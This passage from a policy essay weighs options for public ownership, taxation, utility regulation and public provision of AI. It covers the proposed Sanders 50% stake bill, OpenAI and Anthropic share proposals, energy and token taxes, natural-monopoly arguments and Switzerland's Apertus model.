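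The government has already given Anthropic orders without owning any of it. On 12 June 2026, it suddenly restricted foreign access to some of the company's most advanced models. *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* (Ito, 2026) treats the restriction as confirmation that access to AI had become a strategic concern for other countries.

### A price to protect

The World Socialist Web Site objects that a government with half the shares would have "an overriding fiscal interest in propping up these valuations". The sums involved make this a serious problem. If the fund owned $7 trillion of shares and delaying a model cut their price by 10%, it would lose $700 billion. The possible annual payment of about $1,030 a person would eventually fall by about $100, and the commissioners would have to explain the cut to the whole country.

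A government that taxes AI profits also gains when profits are high, but it loses much less than a shareholder does when share prices fall. Nathan Sanders and Schneier see the same conflict in Norway, where they say the government's dependence on its oil companies has held back climate action. They would therefore use separate methods to raise money from AI companies and to influence the technology.

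The World Socialist Web Site is less convincing when it says the state would be a "junior partner". It wrote this before Sanders published the bill, and an owner with half the votes can block a merger. It also calls Norway's oil fund an instrument of austerity because the government limits annual spending to about 3% of the fund, but such a limit keeps the fund from running out, and Norway has a generous welfare state. The article has a better example from 2022, when the Norwegian government stopped a strike by oil and gas workers on its first day, even though it was collecting the industry's profits for the public.

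The site calls for expropriating the big technology corporations and turning them into public utilities under workers' control. Cooper (2026) makes a similar demand in *Bernie Sanders’ meeting with tech CEO sparks discussion on public ownership*, published on the site of Workers' Voice, another small socialist group. Full ownership would eliminate the share price, but a state company that helped pay for schools would still be under pressure to earn money.

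### Which public?

Jacobin's July article says elected officials shouldn't govern AI either. It proposes first asking whom the technology affects and how deeply, and suggests that workers whose jobs are at risk may have the most at stake. This principle is reasonable, but it doesn't determine who should get a vote. An automated call centre affects the staff who lose their jobs, the customers who spend less time on hold, and perhaps the shops where the staff used to spend their wages. An election avoids this problem by giving every adult citizen one vote, whether or not they care about the issue.

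Many of the people affected are not American citizens. The Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 1.8 million people, many of whom answer calls from American customers. Under the Sanders bill they would receive neither a vote nor a payment. Rikap calls this a "nationalist trap", because people all over the world supplied the data that trained the models. The bill would also affect Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns close to 1.5% of all listed shares in the world. It would roughly halve the value of the fund's holdings in American AI businesses to create a similar American fund.

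Most foreigners would be no worse off, since AI companies already pay them nothing for their data. But the bill would give American voters a direct interest in charging the rest of the world high prices.

In *Nationalization*, John Case (2026) objects to any national remedy. Case, a former union organiser writing in a personal capacity on the Communist Party USA's website, argues that no single state can deal with AI's effects on workers by owning its own companies, because every country is developing AI. National ownership could also intensify the rivalry that American, Canadian and Chinese scientists came to Sanders's April forum to warn about. Case wants the world to "internationalize" AI and the energy supply behind it, but he doesn't say what body would own them.

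He also relies on Marx's theory, which few economists accept, that profit comes only from human labour. The theory implies that AI would destroy profits as it replaced workers, so a fund of AI shares would eventually have nothing to pay out.

### Purpose trusts

Suppose a frontier AI developer has finished a model that could replace most call-centre staff. Under the Sanders bill, its executives could release the model unless the fund's directors brought the matter to the board.

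The economist Peter Dorman would give the decision to purpose trusts, which hold shares to pursue a stated aim rather than to benefit particular people, as ordinary trusts do. In Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), he doubts that a large public stake would produce good results while the very rich have so much political power. With several trusts, different ideas of what AI is for could coexist.

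The trustees would have to consult their founding document. If their purpose was to spread useful knowledge, they would probably release the call-centre model. If it was to protect decent work, they might refuse, or sell it only to employers who retrained their staff. But if one trust refused and another agreed, call centres would buy from the one that agreed. Dorman's pluralism is attractive when people disagree about what to build, but it makes a dangerous or harmful product harder to stop.

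The clothing company Patagonia shows how much depends on the wording of the purpose. In 2022 its founder's family gave all the voting shares to a trust that protects the company's environmental values, and the other shares to a non-profit that spends the dividends on conservation. Two years later, Patagonia told 90 customer-service workers in the United States to move closer to one of seven cities or leave. Protecting those workers was not part of the trust's purpose.

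Trusts and foundations can run very large companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk with about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes, so the company can raise money from investors without giving them control. Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. This is good evidence that foundations are patient owners, but it doesn't show that they would turn down a profitable product.

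The record in AI is worse. OpenAI's non-profit tried to remove the company's chief executive and failed. Anthropic gave a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to choose a growing number of directors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that both structures restrain shareholders but do not protect each company's mission from others who want profit. Schneier and Sanders think market incentives have already co-opted both companies. A trust with a better purpose would still need billions of dollars for computers, and the people who supplied the money would want a return.

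### Workers

Worker representation could mean the developer's own staff or the people whose jobs its products threaten. Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, argues that AI companies should give their employees, whom she calls "labor investors", a say in corporate decisions. Her book *Firms as Political Entities* (2017) proposed two chambers, one for shareholders and one for workers, with major decisions needing a majority in both.

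The engineers who built the call-centre model would probably vote to release it, since many of them own shares and the model wouldn't replace them. In 2023, OpenAI's staff took Altman's side against a board whose duty was to put the mission ahead of profit. Protests by Google's employees did force the company to give up a Pentagon AI project in 2018, but by 2025, as Common Wealth recounts, Google was publicly praising its military contracts.

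Call-centre staff would have more influence over their own employer. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, though the chair, usually a shareholder representative, can break a tie. Volkswagen's workers have even more power, because the state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of the votes and the company needs a two-thirds majority on the board to open or move a plant. After Volkswagen threatened to close German factories in 2024, the union accepted more than 35,000 job cuts by 2030, without compulsory redundancies. Call-centre workers could expect a similar bargain, in which the employer installs the model but cuts jobs slowly and pays people to leave.

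Worker directors don't seem to ruin companies. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared German companies that had to reserve a third of their board seats for workers with slightly younger ones that didn't. They found no effect on wages and, if anything, higher investment in the companies with worker directors. This will disappoint supporters who expect worker directors to transform a company. Volkswagen's board also failed to prevent the company from cheating on emissions tests for years, despite having worker and state representatives.

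The World Socialist Web Site proposes shortening the working week instead of letting anyone lose a job to AI. If an AI model did half the work in a call centre, every worker there would work 20 hours for 40 hours' pay. The employer would save nothing on wages and would also have to pay for the model, so a private company would have little reason to buy it.

A more modest precedent comes from 1970s Scandinavia, where unions and researchers gave workers influence over how employers introduced new machines. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduced resistance to change. Call-centre staff could use the same method to decide which calls an AI should take and when it should pass a distressed customer to a person. But Elmqvist and colleagues concede that no community process can realistically overcome the cost and scale of training the underlying model,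 and they mostly apply their method to products that others build on top of it.

Cooperatives, which belong to their workers or users, have the same difficulty. Tortorici and Scholz (2026), in *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires*, say democratic institutions cannot realistically match the power of the three big cloud companies. A staff-owned call centre could still choose how to use AI and who should gain from it, even if it had to rent the model from Google.

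### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair began discussing abortion in November 2016 and recommended changing the law in April 2017. Voters approved the change in May 2018. The process settled a question that politicians had avoided for decades, but it took 18 months, and a frontier model would be out of date by then.

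An assembly could work faster if it agreed on a general rule in advance, for example that a developer must pay towards retraining workers before it releases a model that replaces many of them. Someone with legal power would still have to adopt and enforce the rule, because assemblies normally only advise.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The model Anthropic trained on the results showed less social bias than a comparison model and performed about as well. The participants influenced how the model behaved, but they didn't decide whether Anthropic should release it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* recommends co-ownership of models to give the public more say in trade-offs between safety and innovation.

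### International ownership

Rikap's international plan is more detailed than Case's. She would link existing state-owned telecommunications and software companies, from Brazil and Uruguay to Vietnam and parts of Europe, to create a public alternative to American cloud services. Unions, civil society groups and experts would help govern it, and a coordinated tax on the technology giants would help pay for it. The linked companies could refuse to develop the call-centre model, or build one that helps staff instead of replacing them, but they couldn't stop OpenAI from selling its own model to the same customers.

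Countries have owned an advanced technology together before. In 1964, governments set up Intelsat to run communications satellites. It launched its first satellite within a year and helped broadcast the 1969 moon landing around the world. The permanent agreement was slower to negotiate and took effect only in 1973. Intelsat grew to more than 140 member countries, which privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat gave the largest investors the most votes, and the United States began with about 61% of the investment. If an AI body worked the same way, the countries that bought the most AI could outvote the Philippines on the call-centre model. One vote per country would protect the Philippines better, but the United States would be unlikely to join on those terms. Congress could create the Sanders fund with a single law, but an international owner of the American companies would need the consent of the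 US government, which has already restricted foreign access to their models.

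## Could the public share the gains without taking control?

The US government already takes 21% of corporations' taxable profits without appointing any of their directors, so the public can profit from a business without running it. Several proposals would apply this idea to AI, some through shares that carry no votes, or too few to matter, and others through new taxes. *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, objects that a government share in profits "inevitably" becomes a say in a company's direction. The corporate income tax is a counterexample. Even when the government took a 10% stake in Intel, it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters.

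### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI published its version on 6 April 2026, in a paper on how governments should prepare for superintelligence. It proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets", a stake in AI's growth (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). AI companies would donate shares, and the returns would go directly to citizens. OpenAI's page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

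Anthropic's position is more cautious than press reports suggest. In its June economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed different policies for different unemployment rates. At about 5% unemployment, it would expand Trump Accounts, the investment accounts the federal government now opens for newborns. Young adults and workers in jobs exposed to AI would get accounts first, followed eventually by all other working-age adults. Shares in AI companies could help fund the accounts, and people could withdraw money to retrain or move. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses in the near future.

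Anthropic considers a sovereign wealth fund with stakes in AI only in its worst scenario, in which unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. The fund is one of several options there, alongside a basic income and part-ownership for workers, and the company says it isn't ready to advocate any of them. Leaving the fund until then is a little odd, because Anthropic wants the accounts to start early so that they have time to grow, and the same reasoning applies to a fund. By the time unemployment reached a record, AI shares might be worth far more, and their owners would be much less willing to part with them.

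### The talks with Trump and Sanders

Altman first offered shares in OpenAI to the Trump administration in 2025. A person familiar with the talks told Semafor that Altman had in mind a cross between Alaska's oil fund and Trump Accounts. The idea became public in the first week of June 2026, just after Sanders proposed his 50% stake. On 5 June, Trump told reporters that making the public a partner in AI would be "a beautiful thing" and "make 'em rich". Industry supporters were thinking of stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

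Altman had met Sanders for nearly an hour that same week, at Altman's request. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*, report that Altman wanted to work with the senator to promote the general idea of public stakes but could not support a 50% stake. Sanders's spokesman said Altman had not committed to any of the senator's main points, and no joint proposal had emerged by early December.

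Trump's officials disagreed about what to do with any shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, Semafor reported in June. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the whole idea. On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company and wanted other leading American AI companies to do the same. The government would probably need an act of Congress to accept, since it had acquired its Intel shares under an existing law, the CHIPS Act.

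Neither side had announced a deal by early December. Anthropic's public offering in November probably made a broad deal harder, because its directors would now have to justify the gift to many new shareholders.

### How much is 5%?

A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). That is enough for a one-time payment of about $125 to each person in the United States. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value every year, the rate in the Sanders bill, each person would get about $6 a year. At the same rate, a fund with 5% of six large technology companies, a stake The Fulcrum valued at around $800 billion, could pay each person about $118 a year.

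OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake would be like raising its corporate tax rate by about four percentage points, if the company paid out all its after-tax profit. Of every $100 in taxable profit, the tax takes $21 and leaves $79 for shareholders. A 5% stake would give the public about $4 of that $79, bringing its total to about $25. Congress cut the rate from 35% to 21% in 2017, so the offer would reverse a little over a quarter of that cut for OpenAI. A 50% stake would bring the public's total to about $60.

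The type of claim also affects who bears the risk. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and makes a profit of $20 billion a year. If its value doubles, its profit rises to $50 billion, and if its value falls by 80%, it makes a loss. The government could own 5% of the shares without votes, own 50% with votes, or charge a 20% tax on profits:

| | 5% stake, no votes | 50% stake, with votes | 20% profits tax |
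|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $50 billion in shares | $500 billion in shares | $4 billion a year |
| Value doubles | $100 billion in shares | $1 trillion in shares | $10 billion a year |
| Value falls by 80% | $10 billion in shares | $100 billion in shares | Nothing |
| Power over a merger | None | Can block it | None |

Shares are wealth, so comparing them with the tax means estimating how much income they could provide each year. If the government sold 5% of its shares each year, the small stake would raise $5 billion, half as much as the tax, in the first year after the company's value doubled. The large stake would raise $50 billion. After a crash, the small and large stakes would still raise $0.5 billion and $5 billion, respectively, because investors will pay something for a company that might recover.

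The losses that keep young technology companies from owing income tax also reduce what they owe later. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected total losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. American companies can generally use past losses to cancel up to 80% of a later year's taxable profit. If OpenAI had a taxable profit of $20 billion in 2030, it might therefore owe the 21% tax on only $4 billion, which comes to $840 million. But shares may not bring in cash for years either. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he expects no "dividends in any normal sense for a very long time".

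None of these sums depends on voting rights. Congress could demand half of the companies' shares as non-voting stock and collect as much as it would under Sanders's bill, while keeping politicians out of the boardroom. That would remove one objection to his bill, but companies could still challenge the demand as a taking, and the government would still gain from a high share price.

The public also needs some way of receiving the money. The government's Intel shares rose in value from $8.9 billion to $42 billion, but the increase appears in no budget document (Fortune, 2026). Income from the government's shareholdings goes back to the government with no specific use attached, according to another Fortune article (2026). A gift of OpenAI shares on the same terms would slightly improve the government's finances, perhaps without citizens ever noticing.

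### Taxing energy, computing or AI's output

Schneier and Nathan Sanders would rather tax AI companies, so that the government doesn't depend on the companies' share prices. In their June essay on Schneier on Security, they favoured Senator Elizabeth Warren's idea of taxing the energy that data centres use, along with a public option to influence the technology.

An energy tax has practical advantages. Data centres already have electricity meters, and a company would owe the tax even while it was losing money. The tax would also raise money from Chinese models running in American data centres, which a public stake in OpenAI would not. Courts have long accepted taxes on the use of a product, so companies would find an energy tax much harder to challenge than the Sanders bill.

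A tax on the electricity data centres use would not raise enough for a large citizens' dividend. American data centres used about 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, so a tax of two cents per kilowatt-hour would have raised about $3.5 billion. To raise the $350 billion a year that Sanders hopes his fund could pay out, the tax would have to be about 66 cents per kilowatt-hour, even if data centres now used three times as much electricity as in 2023. That is several times what American industry pays for electricity, and companies would build their data centres abroad.

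A few billion dollars could still pay for something useful. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning have outlined a programme for workers who lose their jobs to automation. It might initially cost about $700 million a year, and the two-cent tax would raise enough to pay for it five times over.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders say a tax on tokens would have much the same effect as an energy tax. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and developers usually charge for them. But revenue from the two taxes could diverge quickly. If new chips halved the energy needed for each token while customers used twice as many tokens, an energy tax would raise the same amount and a tax per token would raise twice as much. Neither tax closely follows the harm AI does to workers. Generating a silly video can take far more computing than drafting a contract, but the contract is more likely to replace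 somebody's paid work.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood think the best tax depends on how far AI has transformed the economy. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) summarises their work, and Korinek sits on the company's Economic Advisory Council. While people buy most of what the economy produces, a tax on tokens sold to end users works much like a sales tax. But AI systems might eventually use a large share of the economy's resources, for example if companies spent most of their income on building more computers. A tax on what people buy would then miss much of the economy, and taxing computing hardware might work better. A hardware tax discourages investment, so it makes most sense once wages and household spending no longer provide enough revenue.

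The United States taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital, such as profits and investment gains. Suppose the tax rate is 30% on wages and 15% on capital income. If AI shifts $100 billion a year in income from workers to owners, the government loses $15 billion a year just as more people need its help. Higher taxes on capital in general would recover some of that money. They would also reach banks and retailers that gain from AI, which a public fund holding only AI developers' shares would miss. This is a strong reason to prefer a broad tax to public shares if the main worry is inequality.

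The tax expert David Gamage would add a low annual tax on business wealth to the tax on profits, because a company can manipulate its reported profits or dispute its valuation but finds it harder to escape both taxes. A 1% tax on OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion would raise about $8.5 billion a year, even while the company lost money. But as a federal tax, it would face the same unresolved question about taxing wealth as the Sanders bill.

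### Are the companies buying protection?

Altman says a financial interest in OpenAI is the best way to let the public share in AI's gains. Anthropic says AI companies are obliged to share any transformative returns. Trump's reason for sharing the gains was that if people benefit from AI, "they're gonna like it better".

Schneier and Nathan Sanders suspect that AI billionaires expect to get back more than a dollar in favourable policy for every dollar of shares they give up. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, warns that a fund may protect AI companies from regulation and competition. Such a return is plausible, because owners who give away 5% of their company break even if the remaining 95% becomes about 5.3% more valuable. Freedom from government delays could easily be worth that much to OpenAI. Days before the July report, the administration had asked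 it to hold back the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the offer a "political move" in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

Intel's experience supports the suspicion. In August 2025 Trump publicly demanded that its chief executive resign. Within about two weeks, the government had agreed to take its stake in the company and Trump had dropped the demand.

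But the evidence fits a mixture of motives better than a simple bribe. Altman made his first offer in 2025, well before the dispute over GPT-5.6, and he wanted OpenAI's competitors to give up shares too, which would leave OpenAI with no special advantage. The government also lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models on 30 June without any announced transfer of shares. And if a small stake were enough to buy protection, Microsoft and Meta ought to have been keener on the idea.

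Whatever the motive, a public stake could still affect regulation. A 5% stake would give the government only a small financial incentive to avoid rules that lower OpenAI's value. If delaying a model cut that value by 10%, the government would lose about $4 billion, compared with federal spending of roughly $7 trillion a year. The political incentive could be larger, especially if millions of parents could see the loss in their children's Trump Accounts.

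Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, supports small public stakes but would hold them in a fund separate from the agencies that regulate or buy AI. The fund would have few or no voting rights, and the companies would get no exemption from competition law, liability or safety rules. These conditions are sensible, but they would not stop a president from favouring a company that had given him a popular programme.

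A tax would leave the public less obliged to a company than a gift of shares would, because paying what the law requires is not a favour. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown some openness to taxes. OpenAI's April paper recommended higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic said in 2025 that taxes on tokens and computing deserved serious study even though they would reduce its profits. One AI lobbyist told Semafor they doubted that any company would make a real effort to hand over shares, and the same doubt applies to taxes. Congress could test the companies' support by proposing to raise the tax on AI companies' profits from 21% to 25%, which would eventually cost OpenAI's owners about as much as the 5% gift.

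## Could AI be regulated as a utility or provided as a public service?

Governments can influence what AI companies charge and whom they serve without buying them, either by regulating them as public utilities or by running a competing service, as the Postal Service does with parcels. A higher tax on the companies would raise money but would not change their prices or who has access. OpenAI's Sam Altman has encouraged the comparison with utilities, saying he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water".

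Utility law once covered much more than power and water. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) lists railways, telephones, banks, grain elevators and the blacksmiths who shod horses. No checklist defined a utility, but most had three features in common: other businesses depended on them, they sold services that customers could not trade, and something limited competition. AI models fit the first two descriptions well, and hospitals, banks and software companies now build products on them. The main dispute is over whether competition between AI models is limited too.

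### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

The classic reason to regulate a utility is that it is a natural monopoly, meaning one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the formal condition as C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and Q1 and Q2 are the shares two companies would produce instead. A second set of water pipes under the same street, for example, nearly doubles the cost and brings residents no more water.

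AI looks similar at first, because training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent:

| Questions a year | One company | Two companies, half each | Extra cost of having two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion | 50% |
| 1 trillion | $11 billion | $12 billion | 9% |

One company is always cheaper in this example, but the extra cost of a competitor shrinks as the market grows. Many customers would pay 9% more if it gave them a choice of models and made the companies compete for their business.

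In 2023, a monopoly looked quite likely. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. A year later, the research organisation RAND published a more systematic study, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024). It sets out general criteria for a natural monopoly, adapts them to how developers produce models, and applies them to the market of the time. The method is still useful, but the study predates DeepSeek's release of its V3 model at the end of 2024.

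V3 far outperformed GPT-4, yet its training run cost just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. The lower figure excludes the research behind the model, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, but other developers can now copy the method. They also cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $125 million two years later. Prices have also fallen. OpenAI launched o3 in 2025 at $10 per million input tokens, and the more capable GPT-5 that August at $1.25.

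This competition could weaken if developers stop giving away the models that cheap alternatives depend on. *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that Meta is turning to closed models and that Alibaba withdrew free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026.

The two papers also differ on how much user data matters. Goldstein and Salib think it hardly matters any more, because models now improve mostly by practising on problems with checkable answers. Tan and colleagues point to coding tools, which record how skilled programmers set tasks, correct mistakes and decide what to accept. Only the company that runs a tool can learn from its records, so if they turn out to be valuable, the most popular tools could keep increasing their lead.

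Even so, several companies were still competing on both price and quality in late 2026, so there is little reason yet to control the price of AI models. The case for controlling prices is stronger for the businesses that supply AI developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, and Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics chips at 80% to 95%. Goldstein and Salib accept that these markets look much more concentrated than the market for models.

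### How a utility's prices work

American electricity regulation rests on a bargain, which the American Economic Liberties Project's *The Just and Reasonable Utility Prices for Consumers and Businesses Act* (2026) describes. A state lets one private company serve an area, and in return the company serves everyone there at prices that a state commission approves. Private monopolies deliver about 70% of the country's electricity on these terms. The commission calculates how much the company may collect from its customers each year:

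Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (permitted return × invested capital)

Depreciation is the value equipment loses each year as it ages. Invested capital is what the company paid for its equipment, minus the depreciation so far.

Suppose a data centre operator buys $10 billion of chips that last five years. Electricity and staff cost $1 billion a year, the commission permits a 10% return, and taxes equal a quarter of that return. In billions of dollars:

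| Year | Invested capital | Operating costs | Depreciation | Taxes | Permitted return | Allowed revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 3.25 |

At $40,000 a chip, the operator would have 250,000 chips. If they ran constantly, it could charge about $1.94 per chip-hour in the first year and $1.48 in the fifth.

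The permitted return is the owners' profit, and it grows with invested capital. If the operator bought $12 billion of chips to provide the same customers with the same service, its first-year profit would rise from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, and customers would pay $4.9 billion instead of $4.25 billion. American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* (2026) calls this a "spend more, make more" system.

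In 1962, the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson explained that regulated companies gain from over-building when the return they are permitted to earn exceeds the return investors require. If investors would accept 8% and the commission permits 10%, every extra $1 billion of equipment earns the owners $20 million more in its first year than they required. The company gains nothing if the two rates are equal, but nobody knows precisely what return investors require, and companies have good reason to exaggerate it.

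The formula also gives a company little reason to save money. If the operator's engineers cut its electricity bill by $200 million a year, it would keep the savings only until the next price review. This is a bad incentive for AI, where better methods have reduced costs quickly. A regulated developer could earn more by buying another $1 billion of chips than by working out how to do without them.

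Commissions can refuse to count wasteful spending. In the 1980s, several of them made utilities absorb billions of dollars in nuclear plant costs. But it is easier to estimate how much electricity Ohio will need than how many chips the next frontier model will need, since even leading researchers disagree about how best to improve the models.

Chips also go out of date much faster than power stations. If a new design made the operator's chips obsolete after three years, $4 billion of its investment would still be on the books. A monopoly can make its customers keep paying for old equipment, but an operator with competitors would lose customers to companies with newer chips.

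Goldstein and Salib think this kind of regulation would be a disaster for AI, because the government would approve one company and then decide what counted as a good product. They are probably right about setting prices for frontier models. But utility law also includes rules that require neither a monopoly nor a price formula.

### Equal access and separation

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models, and the applications people use. A company that is strong in one layer can favour its own business in the next. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic and also competes with it.

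An equal access rule would require Google to serve all cloud customers, including its own model developers, on the same published terms. Equal treatment is hard to achieve because Google's model team would be paying another part of Google. If Google charges everyone $3 an hour for chips that cost it $1.50 to run, Anthropic spends $3 for each hour it uses, while Google as a whole spends only $1.50 for each hour its own team uses.

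Separating the businesses would solve this, because an independent cloud company would have no models of its own to favour. Congress did something similar in 1906, when the Hepburn Act barred railways from carrying goods in which they had a stake. Narechania and Sitaraman also think separation is easier to enforce, since officials only have to check which businesses a company is in. They suggest separating cloud computing from models and applications, but letting cloud companies keep making chips for now, because chips and cloud computing may work better together.

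The Sanders bill would instead separate a company's AI businesses from its other businesses. Google's AI data centres and its Gemini models would both count as AI businesses, so they could stay together in the new half-public company. That company could still favour Gemini over Anthropic's models.

Narechania and Sitaraman also want common technical standards, so that a business could switch from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rewriting its software. American phone companies must similarly let departing customers keep their numbers.

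Any law based on today's four layers might become outdated. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* points out that the United States regulated telephones, broadcasting and cable separately until digital technology made the distinctions obsolete. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the basic structure of the AI industry has stayed fairly stable even as its products have changed. That was a reasonable answer in 2024, but Google's own AI chips and the cloud companies' own models show how easily one company can span several layers.

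A duty to serve everyone fits AI less well than electricity. A power company rarely needs to know what its customers are doing, but an AI developer has to turn away people who want help with a cyberattack. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (July 2025) shows the difficulty. It begins with warnings about AI's dangers, including OpenAI's that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. It then recommends public utility regulation, along with a public jobs programme, and compares AI models to electricity infrastructure.

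The comparison with utilities supports rules on price and access much better than rules on biological weapons. A utility commission could also set safety conditions, but it would then be doing much of the work of a licensing office. A strict duty to serve might even have forced Anthropic to let the Pentagon use its AI in ways the company had refused.

### Captured commissions

A utility commission deals with the same few companies for decades, and those companies know much more about their costs than the commission does. They also have money to spend on politics. According to Phenomenal World (2026), private utilities set up a trade association in 1933, after the biggest electricity holding companies had collapsed, partly to influence the laws they expected. Congress still broke up the holding companies two years later.

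In 2021, the Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy admitted paying $4.3 million to a man who was about to become chair of the state's utility commission, in return for favourable decisions.

Everyday influence is harder to measure. Groundwork Collaborative's *Gridlocked* (2026) reports that energy bills have risen nearly 40% since 2020 and that utilities requested a record $31 billion in price increases in 2025. Those figures don't prove regulatory capture, because fuel, equipment and most other things also rose in price.

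Sitaraman points out that utility law deliberately helps some businesses. A shop benefits from reliable electricity at a fair price, and a power company will not build a grid unless it expects to recover the cost. He is right, but this also makes capture harder to detect, because an overly generous return for investors can look just like a reasonable one.

### What a public option would provide

With a public option, officials would not have to calculate a private company's costs. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, suggest that public AI could take the form of a national agency, a public chatbot service, or something like a library. A public body could provide any of several things, and each already exists on a small scale:

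- Computing: New York State and seven universities are building shared computing for research through Empire AI, which has its centre in Buffalo, close to plentiful hydropower. Read, in *What if the Post Office had its own A.I. model?*, describes it as a step towards a public alternative.
- Data: the European Union funds open collections of text in many languages, which anyone can use to train models.
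- Models: OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions, is developing fully open models on public supercomputers.
- Access: the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit organisation, uses donated computing to let people use public models for free.

Most people don't own the chips needed to run a large model, so a free download is of little use to them without the last of these services.

In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier argues that a public model would set a baseline of price, quality and ethics that companies would have to match or beat. If private chatbots cost $20 a month and a public one of similar quality cost $8, the companies would have to cut their prices or offer something worth the extra $12. Narechania and Sitaraman call the public price a "floor", but it would work more like a ceiling on what private companies could charge.

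A public model puts pressure on private prices only if its quality is similar. One that is two years out of date competes only with two-year-old AI, which companies already give away. Public computing might affect prices more, because three companies dominate the private market and a chip-hour from a public data centre is a fairly close substitute for one of theirs.

### What Switzerland has built

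Switzerland's Apertus is the best test so far of AI as a public service. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, and version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. The new version can understand images and reason through a problem before answering. It can also handle 262,144 tokens at a time, four times as many as before, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Anyone can download the model and inspect its training data and code.

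*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus has had four million downloads and that at least 70 outside projects use it. That is respectable for a public model, but in early 2026 people were downloading one of Meta's small Llama models about six million times a month. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model.

Apertus does best where privacy and languages matter. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive official documents, especially in its migration office. Journalists at the Basel news outlet Bajour use it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). Current AI, which works on public-interest AI, has chosen it as the basis for a chatbot.

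Apertus is weak at programming, mathematics and tasks with many steps, for which companies now pay large sums. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus and likes it, estimated that the first version was around two years behind the best American models. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested it for answering residents' questions, had not yet used it for any client. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models".

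Part of the gap comes from respecting copyright, which many on the left would support but which means going without material that private companies use.

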